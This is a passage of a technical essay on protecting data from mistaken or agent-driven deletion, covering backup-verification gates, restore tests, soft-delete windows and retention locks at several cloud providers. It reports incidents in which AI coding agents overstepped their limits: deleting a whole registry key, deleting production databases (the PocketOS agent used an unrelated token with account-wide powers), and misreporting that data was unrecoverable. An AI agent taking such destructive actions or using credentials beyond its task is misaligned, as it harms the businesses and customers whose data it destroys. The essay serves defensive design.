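Zeng and Yang (2026), in *Spike-Killer*, made a snapshot mandatory after a smaller accident. They were using an AI-assisted workflow to investigate stuttering in a video game on one Windows laptop. The workflow was supposed to remove a remote-control program's leftover entry from the "Run" key in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. This key lists programs that start automatically when a user logs in. An agent-assisted command instead deleted the entire machine-wide key.

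A check after the command found that the key was missing. The workflow had already listed the entries for Windows Security, the audio driver and the game's anti-cheat software, so it was possible to reconstruct them. Zeng and Yang drew four rules from the accident:

- Identify the exact object, and its type, before deleting it.
- Reject the deletion of a container when the request was to delete one value inside it.
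- Take a complete snapshot of the original values first.
- Afterwards, compare the target and its neighbours with what they should be.

The accident shows why the snapshot has to cover everything the command can reach. A snapshot of only the unwanted entry would have been recent, independent and easy to test, but it would not have restored the audio driver's entry. Grigorev made a similar mistake about scope when he thought `terraform destroy` would remove only the duplicates. Zeng and Yang also warn that human approval is not enough if the proposed target is misleading, and that a rollback may be incomplete. They report one incident on one machine, so they don't estimate how often such errors happen. They also acknowledge that their prototype doesn't yet enforce every safeguard they describe.

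### When the check passes and the data are still at risk

A backup can disappear between the check and the deletion because someone deletes it to save money or its retention period ends. The deletion can also remove the backup. At DataTalks.Club, a check at 22:59 would have found the 02:00 snapshot in the list, but the deletion then removed it. The independence condition therefore refers to s′ and not to the current state.

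Zheng and colleagues closed a similar gap by putting the condition inside the database write. That is harder here, because the backup and the original are often in different services and no single operation covers both. A gate can instead change the order of the steps:

1. Stop new writes to the database.
2. Place a hold on the backup so that nobody can delete it and it cannot expire.
3. Check the five conditions.
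4. Delete the original.
5. Keep the hold until n + r has passed.

If the gate checks the backup before placing the hold, the gap remains. The hold also has to apply to the principal that requested the deletion, which is what locked backup vaults are for. Stopping writes matters because even a good copy lacks every change made after time c.

An empty backup can also pass a check that tests only whether the backup is recent and restorable. During his recovery, Grigorev created a new, empty database to hold the restored data. A snapshot of that database would have passed such a check but been worthless. An agent could also make a useless backup without bad intent. If it receives the error "no backup from the last 24 hours", the obvious next step is to make one, and it may copy the wrong database or one whose tables are already gone.

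Checking size and row counts catches the most obviously bad backups. If `bookings` had 80,000 reservations last week and the new backup has none, the gate should block the operation. It should compare the backup with older copies as well as the live database, because the live database may itself be damaged.

The last kind of failure is accepting an unverified claim that a copy exists. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, tested a gate in which one component keeps notes on security-relevant facts and a judge, also an AI model, approves or rejects each action. In one adversarial test, the judge rejected the deletion of a confidential document, partly because it was irreversible. It later approved the same deletion after the user claimed that copies remained elsewhere, though neither the judge nor the note-keeping component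 could verify this.

Agents' own statements about backups can be wrong too. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, and told him that it couldn't be restored. According to IT Brew's *How to spot rogue database behavior* (2025), a Replit executive said that the database had snapshots and that Lemkin could roll it back with one click. The agent's error might have led Lemkin to give up on data he could recover. If an agent instead reported a backup that didn't exist, a gate that relied on the report would allow a permanent loss.

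A gate should therefore use a claim about a backup only to decide where to look. If the agent names a snapshot, the gate can use its own credentials to look it up in the storage service, and read the result of the latest restore test from a record the agent cannot edit. If the backup is supposedly in a system the gate cannot reach, the condition is unproven and the gate should send the request to a person who can check.

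### What a restore test costs and what it establishes

Backup tests range from almost free to expensive, and each level catches different faults.

| Test | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the file exists and has a plausible size | GitLab's empty storage | A corrupt file |
| Restore it and run one read query | A file that does not restore | Missing data in other tables |
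| Compare row counts for every table | GitLab's missing webhooks | Wrong values in the right number of rows |
| Run the application on the restored copy | Missing settings that the application needs | Faults in features that nobody tries |

Grigorev's nightly test is at the second level. It shows that the backup restores to a working database, which he had not known before February. But a query that counts rows also succeeds when the count is zero, so the workflow would need to compare the count with an expected minimum to detect an empty table.

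Restoring the backup also measures the restore time, r, which can't be determined by inspecting the file. In one case at GitLab, an Azure disk snapshot took more than a week to restore. A company with a recovery time objective of eight hours would want to find out about such a delay from a test.

To avoid blocking deletions until the latest backup has been tested, the age limit has to be at least the interval between backups plus the time from backup to test result. Grigorev's test of the 02:00 backup finishes at about 03:30. Until then, the newest tested copy is from the previous night and is up to 25.5 hours old, so a gate that required a tested backup less than 24 hours old would block every deletion between 02:00 and 03:30.

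Testing less often takes fewer resources but widens that gap. With a weekly test, the newest tested copy can be more than seven days old. Some organisations may accept an untested backup from last night if last week's passed, because the same procedure made both. That is reasonable until the procedure changes. If the database is upgraded but the export tools are not, a test passed before the upgrade doesn't show that later exports will work. GitLab's exports failed because of this kind of mismatch.

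A rough calculation shows when testing a backup before a single deletion is worth the price. Suppose that one deletion in 100 is a mistake and, independently, one untested backup in 20 is unusable. Then one deletion in 2,000 causes a loss that a test would have prevented. If a test costs €2, it pays for itself when the average loss exceeds €4,000. These figures are invented, and the cases in this section can't supply real ones because people mostly publish failures. One exception is an IT Brew article that quotes an executive at the database company SingleStore, whose colleagues deleted 85 terabytes around 2012 but had backups to recover from.

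Given those figures, a test is easy to justify for a hotel's only record of its reservations, but not for a temporary database that a script will rebuild tomorrow. A practical rule would require the full set of conditions for production data, and either a final snapshot or nothing for the rest. Production databases are deleted rarely enough that waiting half an hour for a fresh test is a minor inconvenience.

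Restore tests have their own risks. A restored copy contains real customer data, so it needs the same access controls as the original. It may also send requests to external systems, which is why GitLab removed webhooks from its test copies. A nightly test like Grigorev's ends by deleting a database, so a program with permission to delete databases runs unsupervised every night. If somebody gives it the wrong name, it could delete the production database. Deletion protection on that database is a good defence, provided the program lacks permission to turn it off.

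## Soft delete and its recovery window

A backup requirement applies before a deletion starts, while soft delete gives people time to undo one afterwards. Soft delete helps with mistakes that a deletion protection flag doesn't stop, such as when someone confidently deletes the wrong database, because nobody has to recognise the mistake in advance.

### From delete request to purge

Railway has published simplified code for its own version of soft delete. The company stores customers' data on volumes, which are virtual disks. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes what happens when a customer deletes one from the dashboard:

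1. Authorise the request. The server checks that the user has access to the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication, if it is set up.
2. Mark the volume as deleted. A program writes a deletion date, 48 hours ahead, in the volume's database record.
3. Hide the volume from normal use. According to a support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a thread on Railway's forum, the volume is effectively frozen and customers can't browse its files.
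4. Start the timer. The program emails the administrators and waits.
5. Allow undo. If somebody cancels, the program clears the deletion date and restores the volume.
6. Purge. If nobody cancels, a second program detaches the volume, destroys the data on the physical machine and updates the database.

In the notation used earlier, R(s) stays true until step 6, provided someone is able to undo the deletion.

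If an error interrupts the wait before deletion, the program clears the deletion date and reports the failure, so the volume stays. But an earlier function deletes the volume immediately and irreversibly if the request doesn't specify a delay, or if it lacks the user's identity or the record of the change. Delaying any deletion with incomplete details would be safer.

Hiding soft-deleted data helps people notice the loss while they can still undo it. Google Cloud leaves soft-deleted files out of normal listings, and nobody can read or change them. If the hotel's reservations vanish this way, its booking page stops working within minutes and staff start looking for the cause. On Railway, the hiding may be incomplete. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 reported recreating a deleted database service and attaching the old volume to it. The website was running again,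 so there was no outage to warn anyone that Railway still planned to destroy the volume on 12 August.

Recovery doesn't always restore everything either. Microsoft notes that customers who recover a deleted vault in Azure Key Vault, its store for encryption keys and passwords, must recreate some of the vault's access assignments and event subscriptions. If a file restored through Google's service replaces a newer one with the same name, Google keeps the newer file in an archived or soft-deleted state, so the customer can recover it too.

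### Windows at four providers

The table compares recovery windows at four providers. The values come from Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* and its soft delete overview, Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview*, AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* and Railway's statements. AWS KMS is Amazon's service for encryption keys.

| Service | Default window | Allowed values | Who chooses | Purge before the window ends |
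|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or 0 to turn it off | Anyone who can edit the bucket (the container for the files) | Not possible |
| Azure Key Vault | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Whoever creates the vault, and nobody can change it later | Needs a separate permission, and is impossible with purge protection on |
| AWS KMS keys | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | The principal that requests the deletion | No request can set a wait below 7 days |
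| Railway volumes | 48 hours | 48 hours | Railway | Customers cannot do it themselves |

The longest defaults are for encryption keys, which makes sense because a company may need a key only when it opens an old archive. AWS makes a KMS key unusable as soon as somebody schedules its deletion. Any attempt to use the key during the waiting period fails, but it is good evidence that somebody still needs the key. Customers can set an alarm for such attempts, according to AWS.

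In AWS, an agent that requests the deletion of a key chooses how long others have to cancel it. A company can limit that choice with an access rule, for example one that requires the maximum of 30 days. In Google Cloud, an agent with permission to edit a bucket can set its recovery window to zero before deleting anything.

### How long a window needs to be

Let W be the length of the window, n the time until somebody notices the deletion, and t the time that person then needs to undo it. Recovery is possible only if n + t < W.

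Suppose an agent deletes the hotel's supplier accounts on Friday at 18:00. Only the office staff use them, and they notice on Monday at 09:00, so n is 63 hours. A 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday at 18:00, fifteen hours before they noticed. A seven-day window stays open until the following Friday at 18:00, which leaves 105 hours to find out what happened and restore the data.

With the 48-hour window, the staff would also be too late to recover anything deleted from Friday night up to 09:00 on Saturday. A long weekend requires a longer window. If the office closes at 18:00 on Thursday and opens at 09:00 on Tuesday, n is 111 hours, so even a four-day window is too short.

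The right length for the recovery window depends mainly on how often people use the data. A short window could be enough for a live booking system. The archive of old conference bookings in the earlier example, which nobody opened for 19 days, would need a window of at least 30 days.

A warning can make n much shorter. Railway emails workspace administrators a restoration link, which also reduces t. But an email that arrives on time doesn't help if the hotel's only administrator doesn't read email at weekends.

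The response to the delete command can mislead people as well. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon ran Railway's delete command and got a message that the volume was deleted, but it still appeared in the list. The message left out the 48-hour window, so the customer assumed the command had failed and tried several other ways to delete the volume. The dashboard didn't show the volume because no service was attached to it, and an email was the only sign that a deletion was pending. alfer-svg described the same problem in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*.

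Both customers wanted the volume gone, so the confusion did no harm to their data. An agent that receives the same output could also conclude that the deletion failed and try another method that has no recovery window. A response such as "queued for deletion, recoverable for 48 hours" would give people and agents the facts they need.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS lost its production database on Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

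According to Crane, a coding agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing. When the agent encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. To do so, it looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token, which PocketOS had created to manage domain names, also allowed deletions across the account.

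The agent sent a single API request, `volumeDelete`, which deleted the volume holding the production database along with its backups. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On Monday 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported.

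A customer who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. That would have been plenty of time, since n was at most ten minutes, but the agent used the older API request, which destroyed the volume at once.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent sent the request, because the model produced it afterwards, when Crane asked for a reason.

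Abdelwahab, writing for Railway after the recovery, agrees with Crane about the token, the API request and the lack of any undo, but their accounts differ on other points.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | A cascading delete made them look unavailable in the dashboard |
| Could Railway recover the data? | No answer after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |
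| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious |
| What was the main fault? | The design of Railway's API and backups, and Cursor's failed safeguards | An older API request that bypassed protections available elsewhere |

The accounts differ on recovery largely because Crane wrote before Railway had found the data. The disagreement over the backups is harder to settle. A cascading delete also removes the records that depend on the deleted one, in this case the backups. Abdelwahab's wording suggests that the backups still existed but the customer couldn't see them. But he also says that Railway now delays deleting backups too, which suggests that the request had at least begun to delete them.

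Railway's database documentation supports Crane's general criticism. As of August 2026, it still warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups and that these backups don't protect against deletion of the volume. The backups would therefore fail the independence condition for a verified backup.

Railway also keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, even if the customer hasn't set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used to restore PocketOS, though a reply on the company's forum mentions a snapshot.

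### A window has to cover every path

A principal can often delete the same data in several ways, each with its own recovery window, and the shortest window determines how well the data is protected. The PocketOS volume had a 48-hour window for deletions through the dashboard and none for deletions through the API, so W was effectively zero for an agent with a token.

Railway added its windows one path at a time:

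- In March 2025, the company introduced a 48-hour wait for whole projects, according to Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025).
- In August 2025, it did the same for volumes. Before then, deleting a volume was final, as Railway (2025) told customers.
- In late April 2026, it extended the wait to volume deletions through the API, which Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced with a reference to the agent's deletion.

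The gap in the API was known before April's incident. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the request would permanently delete the volume and all its data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost a production database through the same request. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how the customer had two conflicting volumes and deleted the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions in the dashboard and that the API bypassed it.

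Customers can easily assume that a recovery window covers more than it does. In *Accidental Deletions of live Environment* (ebuka101), a company cited Abdelwahab's first article when it asked Railway to restore a whole environment that one of its engineers had deleted about 24 hours earlier. The reply was that the article didn't cover environments and the deletion was final. The thread is undated, so Railway may have changed this since. According to a May 2026 reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), the 48-hour window applied to a deleted volume but not to one that the customer had wiped.

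Google's soft delete has a similar gap. It protects files and buckets, but customers can't use it to restore them after deleting the project that contains them. Google recommends placing a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion, or keeping copies of important data in a different project.

In its review of a 2022 outage in which it deleted customers' sites by mistake, the software company Atlassian promised to use soft deletes across all its systems and to prevent any deletion of customer data that had not first gone through one. This is the right standard, though outsiders can't easily check that it covers every path. An organisation can test its own systems by listing each operation that removes data, including wipes, overwrites and deletions of the parent project, then trying each on a disposable copy. Such a test on Railway would have shown the difference between the dashboard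 and the API.

### Early purge

People sometimes have good reasons to destroy soft-deleted data before the window ends. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer on the free plan couldn't deploy a new service because a deleted volume still counted towards a resource limit. The reply was that customers can't force a volume's deletion during the 48 hours. Abdelwahab's code accepts a signal that overrides the wait, so Railway itself could presumably end it early.

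Railway introduced a recovery window for whole projects in 2025, along with a "force delete" option. If one principal can use both ordinary delete and force delete, the window becomes an extra step, much like a deletion-protection flag that the same principal can turn off. It still helps if somebody notices a mistake between the two commands, but it does little against an agent that treats the purge as the next part of a cleanup.

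Azure requires a separate permission for the purge. A company can let its developers delete keys and give only a security team the right to purge them, so destroying a key immediately takes two people. This works only if the company keeps the roles separate, because the subscription owner can purge too. Purge protection stops everyone from purging until the recovery window ends, but Microsoft leaves it off by default.

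### What happens when someone shortens the window

The effect of a shorter window on data already deleted depends on when the system fixes the purge date. There are two possible designs:

- The system sets the date at the moment of deletion. Later changes to the window affect only later deletions.
- The system compares the age of the deleted data with the current setting. Cutting the window from 30 days to one would then destroy everything deleted more than a day ago.

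Google uses the first design. If the hotel deletes a file on Monday under a seven-day policy and somebody turns soft delete off on Tuesday, the file remains recoverable until the next Monday. For the same reason, making the window longer on Sunday doesn't give the hotel more time to recover that file, so anyone who wants to keep it has to restore it before the original window ends.

If an agent turns off soft delete, the files it has already deleted therefore keep their recovery window, but any it deletes afterwards have none. Changes to Google's soft delete setting can take up to 30 seconds to take effect. A gate that turns soft delete on before allowing a deletion should wait at least that long, or the data could still be lost permanently.

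In Azure Key Vault, nobody can change the recovery window after creating the vault. On AWS, a principal with permission to cancel and schedule key deletions could replace a key's 30-day wait with a seven-day one, unless an access rule sets a higher minimum. That would bring the purge forward but still leave a week to notice.

### The cost of keeping deleted data

Soft-deleted data still takes up space. If a company deletes D gigabytes a day and the window is W days, it stores about D × W gigabytes of deleted data at any time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* explains that customers pay the same rate for this data as they did before they deleted it.

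At an invented price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, the monthly costs would be:

| Data deleted per day | 7-day window | 90-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GB | 140 GB, €2.80 | 1,800 GB, €36 |
| 5,000 GB | 35,000 GB, €700 | 450,000 GB, €9,000 |

For the hotel, even the longest window costs less than an hour of somebody's work. For a company that processes large amounts of temporary data, the same window could be expensive. With a seven-day window, a file deleted after one hour takes up storage for 169 hours.

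Google advises customers to put temporary data in a separate bucket with soft delete off. This is better than turning soft delete off everywhere to save money, but the separation has to be reliable, because an important file in the temporary bucket has no recovery window.

### Personal data that an organisation has to erase

A recovery window can conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people in some circumstances require an organisation to erase their data without undue delay. The organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done. The regulation doesn't set a recovery window, and it is hard to describe data as erased if the organisation can restore it with one command.

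Suppose a guest asks the hotel on 1 June to erase a scanned passport, and the hotel deletes the file on 5 June. With Google's default window, Google purges the file on 12 June. With a 90-day window, the scan remains recoverable until 3 September, long after the hotel has to answer the guest. Google doesn't allow an early purge, so the hotel can't bring that date forward after deleting the file.

One solution is to keep passport scans in a bucket with a short window and use longer windows for data that doesn't identify anyone. Another is to allow early purges for erasure requests only, with a second person's approval. This meets the request sooner but creates a way to destroy data immediately, which an agent shouldn't be able to use by itself.

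Undo can also bring back data that the organisation was right to delete. If the hotel restores a whole bucket after an accident, the guest's scan may return with everything else. The hotel therefore needs a record of completed erasure requests so that it can repeat the erasures after a restore.

### Copies that a provider happens to keep

Providers sometimes hold copies that customers can't see of data they have deleted. These copies have rescued several companies, but a recovery window is different because the provider states in advance how long the data will last and how to get it back.

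AWS says a deleted RDS database might be recoverable for up to six days and tells customers to contact its support team immediately. It doesn't specify which databases qualify, how recent the recovered data would be, how long recovery takes or what happens if the attempt fails. Six days is the upper limit, and AWS doesn't promise that the data will still exist on day two. DataTalks.Club got its database back in about a day from a copy AWS had kept, which shows that recovery can work but not how often it does.

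AWS does promise a recovery window for virtual disks. According to *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), customers can set a retention period for deleted volumes and recover any volume within it, with its permissions and encryption settings. The customer therefore knows the recovery window W in advance and doesn't have to persuade anyone to restore the volume.

Railway's disaster backups are also hidden copies, kept for hardware failures and similar emergencies. The two deletions of April 2026 show that customers can't rely on them to recover deleted data. PocketOS got its data back after a public campaign. When antjanlaban asked whether Railway had any infrastructure-level snapshot, the public reply was that the deletion was permanent, with no offer to look for one. Railway may have treated the cases differently for technical reasons that it has not published.

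In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer had deleted the contents of a production database with a database command and asked for the same check that PocketOS received. The reply called the two scenarios very different. Railway's snapshot covered the deletion of a volume, whereas this deletion happened inside the database on a volume that still existed.

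After an accident, a company should contact its provider at once, because a hidden copy may exist and may not last. But its recovery plan should include only the windows the provider has promised. For an RDS database with no retained backups or snapshots, that means treating W as zero.

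## Retention locks that administrators cannot lift

A retention lock protects data from the moment someone applies it, and in its strictest form nobody can end it early, including the administrator who set it. Soft delete, by contrast, takes effect only when someone deletes the data, and a principal with enough rights can often turn it off beforehand.

These locks rely on write-once storage, also called WORM (write once, read many). People can read a stored file but can't change or delete it before a set date. Financial companies use this storage to meet record-keeping rules, such as Rule 17a-4(f) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It can also protect a backup from an agent with an administrator's credentials.

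### A delete request against a locked file

Amazon's S3 file storage has a retention lock called Object Lock. It requires versioning, so S3 keeps the old version of a file when somebody replaces it. Each lock covers a single version, according to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*.

Suppose the hotel exports `bookings` to S3 on 1 June and locks the file in the strictest mode until 1 July. On 10 June, an agent cleaning up the storage decides the export is unnecessary.

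| Request | What S3 does | The locked export |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the file without naming a version | Reports success and adds a delete marker | Hidden but intact |
| Delete that exact version | Returns an "Access Denied" error | Intact |
| Upload an empty file under the same name | Stores the empty file as a new version | Intact as an older version |
| Move the end date to 11 June | Refuses | Intact |
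| Delete that exact version on 2 July | Deletes it | Gone for good |

The first response is misleading. A delete marker is a placeholder that makes S3 treat the file as deleted in most ways, so a restore script could report that the backup is missing. According to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*, the lock doesn't cover the marker. Staff can remove the marker to make the file reappear.

An agent could also misread the "Access Denied" error as a sign that it needs better credentials, although in the strictest mode no credential would allow the request. The PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by searching for a token.

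### Governance mode, compliance mode and legal holds

Let L be the date when a lock ends and d the date of a delete request. For a principal with permission to delete files, S3 permanently deletes a version only if both of these are true:

- there is no legal hold on the version
- either d ≥ L, or the principal can bypass the lock.

A principal can bypass the lock only in governance mode. This requires a special permission, and the request must explicitly specify the bypass. In compliance mode, nobody can bypass the lock, change the mode or move L earlier, not even the root user, who has full rights over the account.

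Governance mode is weaker in the web console than in scripts. The console adds a bypass request by default, so an administrator with the bypass permission can delete a locked version there without being refused. A script has to include the request explicitly.

A legal hold has no end date, so it suits a lawsuit or an audit of unknown length. It keeps protecting the version after L has passed, and the permission to bypass governance mode doesn't override it. But anyone with the permission for legal holds can remove one, so it works much like a deletion-protection flag.

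S3 also has a setting called an event hold, which keeps L a fixed time ahead of the present while the hold is on. If the hotel chooses 90 days and somebody releases the hold on 1 June, S3 fixes L at 30 August. An agent can't make L earlier by shortening the 90 days before releasing the hold, because S3 never moves L to an earlier date than its current one. In compliance mode, the hotel therefore has 90 days to notice that somebody released the hold.

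### Similar locks at three providers

AWS Backup, a separate service, keeps backups of databases and other resources in containers called vaults, and customers can lock a whole vault. Azure has locks for files (which it calls blobs) and for backup vaults. Google Cloud can lock a whole bucket or individual files. The table is based on documentation from AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Lock | Form that some principals can lift | Permanent form | What customers can still change once it is permanent |
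|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Lengthen the retention |
| AWS Backup vault | Governance mode | Compliance mode, after a trial period | Delete the vault once it is empty |
| Azure files | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | Lengthen the retention, at most five times if the policy covers a whole container |
| Azure backup vault | Enabled | Enabled and locked | Lengthen the retention of backups |
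| Google bucket | Unlocked policy | Locked policy | Lengthen the retention |
| Google file | Unlocked mode | Locked mode | Lengthen the retention |

Customers can lengthen the retention of a locked file but can't shorten it. This stops an agent from shortening the lock as a first step towards deletion. It also stops people from correcting an end date that is too late.

Azure's limit of five extensions can cause problems even for careful customers. A company that extends a container's lock by one month at a time while it waits for a court case to end runs out of extensions after five months. A legal hold would be a better choice.

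The locks also differ in how they treat existing data. Google's bucket policy covers every file already in the bucket and counts from when each file was created. Under a one-year policy, a one-month-old file must stay for another 11 months, while a two-year-old file can be deleted at once. In AWS Backup, a vault's retention limits apply only to new backups. A backup made with a seven-day retention period still expires after seven days, even if the customer later locks the vault with a 30-day minimum.

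Turning on a lock in Azure doesn't save a file that an agent has already soft-deleted. Microsoft warns that Azure still destroys the file when its recovery window ends, so staff have to restore it before turning on the lock.

### The trial period before a lock becomes permanent

Because a permanent lock cannot be undone, most providers let customers try a removable version first. S3 customers can test their settings in governance mode. Google's unlocked policies and Azure's unlocked and enabled states stay removable indefinitely unless someone makes them permanent.

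AWS Backup uses a timer instead. A customer who chooses compliance mode sets a "grace time" of at least 72 hours, during which a principal with the right permission can still remove the lock. The lock automatically becomes permanent when the grace time ends.

AWS notes that a vault's `Locked` property is true both during the grace time and after it. A gate that checks only this property would treat the backups as safe from everyone, even if an agent with administrator rights could still remove the lock. The gate must also check that the vault is in compliance mode and that its `LockDate`, when the grace time ends, has passed.

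Microsoft recommends that customers lock a file policy within a reasonable time, typically under 24 hours. A short trial limits how long somebody can remove the guard, but it may be too short to reveal mistakes. Suppose the hotel locks a vault on Monday with a minimum retention of 30 days and a grace time of three days. Its weekly backup runs on Sunday and is set to be kept for only 14 days. AWS Backup rejects backup jobs outside the vault's limits, so the first failure comes three days after the lock became permanent. The hotel could still correct the backup job, but not the vault's minimum. A trial should last long enough for every scheduled backup to run at least once.

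### How locked data can still be lost

Claims that nobody can delete locked data are mostly accurate within the service that holds the lock, but a lock doesn't guarantee that the data will be present, readable and correct when somebody needs it.

#### The lock expires

Once the retention period has passed, the data can be deleted like any other file. A cleanup script that runs every night and ignores errors will fail until the lock ends, then succeed. In a locked Google bucket, a customer's automatic deletion rule takes effect only after the retention period ends. Azure allows deletion after the period ends but still blocks overwriting.

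#### The encryption key disappears

AWS warns that Object Lock doesn't protect against the loss or deletion of encryption keys. If the hotel locks an export for seven years under its own KMS key, an agent with rights over the key could schedule the key's deletion, making the export permanently unreadable in about a week unless somebody cancels the deletion.

Google Cloud says it closes this gap by refusing to destroy a key version (one generation of a key) while any file that depends on it is locked or on hold. Someone can still disable the key, which makes the files unreadable until it is re-enabled.

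Azure only partly protects locked data against the loss of its encryption key. Microsoft requires customers who encrypt their storage with their own key to keep it in a vault with soft delete and purge protection on. They then have between 7 and 90 days to recover a deleted key, which can cover a 30-day lock but not a seven-year one.

On AWS, the simplest remedy is to use a key that AWS manages, because customers can't delete those. A company that needs to control its own key should keep that key for as long as it keeps the data. *FSISEC10*, AWS's guidance for financial companies, also recommends giving only key administrators the right to delete keys.

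#### The account closes

AWS names one way to delete S3 files in compliance mode early, which is to delete the whole AWS account. When a customer closes an account that contains a backup vault, AWS suspends the account for 90 days. If nobody reopens it in that time, AWS deletes the backups, even from a locked vault.

Google Cloud automatically places a lien on the project when a customer locks a bucket's retention policy. But the project's owner can remove the lien, so the project-level protection is again a flag that an administrator can lift. For locks on individual files, Google Cloud promises the lien only "at best effort" and tells customers how to check that it exists.

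Azure blocks the deletion of a storage account if any container in it has a locked time-based policy, according to Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. But if a customer stops paying, the normal data retention terms of the contract apply even while a lock is active, so a company whose card expires could lose data that its own administrators could not delete.

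#### The locked data is already wrong

A retention lock preserves a backup whether or not its contents are good. Suppose the hotel exports its archive of old conference bookings at 02:00 every night, locks each copy for 14 days and then deletes it. An agent empties the archive at 10:00 on 1 March, and the accountant opens it on 20 March. The last good copy expired on 15 March, so the hotel has only 14 days of locked, empty copies.

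S3 requires a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, when somebody uploads a file with a retention period. The checksum can detect damage during the upload but not an export that was already empty, so a locked backup still needs a restore test.

A locked backup can also be temporarily unusable. For virtual machines on EC2, AWS notes that one setting can disable a backup's machine image and block a restore, even if the backup is in a locked vault. Re-enabling the image fixes this, but the hotel would lose time during an outage.

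#### New data gets weaker protection

A retention lock on existing backups doesn't guarantee that new ones will be locked. Customers can't turn off Object Lock for an S3 bucket, but they can change the default retention period for new files. Uploading a file with its own retention settings also overrides the default, so an agent could upload a new export with a one-day lock to a bucket where the default is 30 days. AWS lets customers set a minimum retention period in the bucket's access rules and separately deny changes to the default.

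In Azure, a new version of a file inherits the default policy of its account or container, if there is one, according to Microsoft's *Version-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*. If a customer locks or extends a policy and Azure switches to the second region before that change has synchronised, the customer has to make the change again.

A permanent lock on a Google bucket handles this problem best, because it covers future files and nobody can reduce it. But it can't make anyone upload a new backup. Azure's locked backup vaults have the same limit. Customers can't stop a backup and delete its existing data, but they can stop new backups and keep the old ones. The old backups are then safe, but the newest one gets older each day. If the recovery point objective is 24 hours, the hotel misses it from the second day.

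### What a permanent lock costs

The lock itself is free or nearly free. AWS charges nothing extra for locking a backup vault, and Microsoft charges the same for locked storage as for ordinary storage, apart from small fees for changing some policies. The expense comes from storing data that the customer wants to delete but can't.

Suppose storage costs a constant €0.02 per gigabyte per month, an invented price. The table compares the intended cost of a lock with the cost if someone sets a permanent lock with the wrong retention period.

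| Locked data | Intended period | Intended cost | Period entered by mistake | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel export, 20 GB | 30 days | €0.40 | 30 years | €144 |
| Test export, 2,000 GB | 7 days | About €9 | 7 years | €3,360 |
| Company archive, 50,000 GB | 1 year | €12,000 | 100 years | €1.2 million |

A customer can mistakenly set a retention period that is far too long, because AWS and Google accept periods of up to 100 years and Azure accepts up to 400. If a customer sets a backup's retention to "Always" in AWS Backup, AWS keeps that backup forever, and nobody can delete it once the vault's grace time has passed.

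With a permanent lock, lengthening the retention period cannot be undone. An agent that finds a 30-day lock and decides that a longer one is safer could commit a company to decades of payments with one request. In S3, any user with permission to set a retention period can extend one. A gate that stops agents from shortening locks should also limit how far they can lengthen them. AWS supports such a limit in a bucket's access rules and gives an example that rejects any period over ten days. The rule checks only the period in the request, so customers also have to restrict event holds, which can move L past the limit later.

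Ordinary work creates extra locked data as well. If a program uploads a 100 GB file to Google in pieces and then joins them, the bucket's retention policy also locks the pieces. The company pays to store another 100 GB until the retention period ends, which costs €168 over seven years at the same price. Google advises against this upload method in buckets with a retention policy.

Retention locks can break software that changes data after writing it. Some Azure backup programs create a file and then add to it, which Microsoft warns will fail under an active retention policy unless the customer allows such additions. Microsoft also discourages locking the disk of a running virtual machine, because the lock either blocks the machine's writes or saves each one as a new version.

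Azure can lock backups for less time than it keeps them, which limits the cost of mistakes. Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China describes a vault that keeps backups for 180 days but locks them for only the first 30. With nightly backups of 20 GB, the vault would hold 3,600 GB, but only 600 GB would be locked at any time. The hotel could delete the other 3,000 GB to save €60 a month, but an agent with the right permissions could delete that data too.

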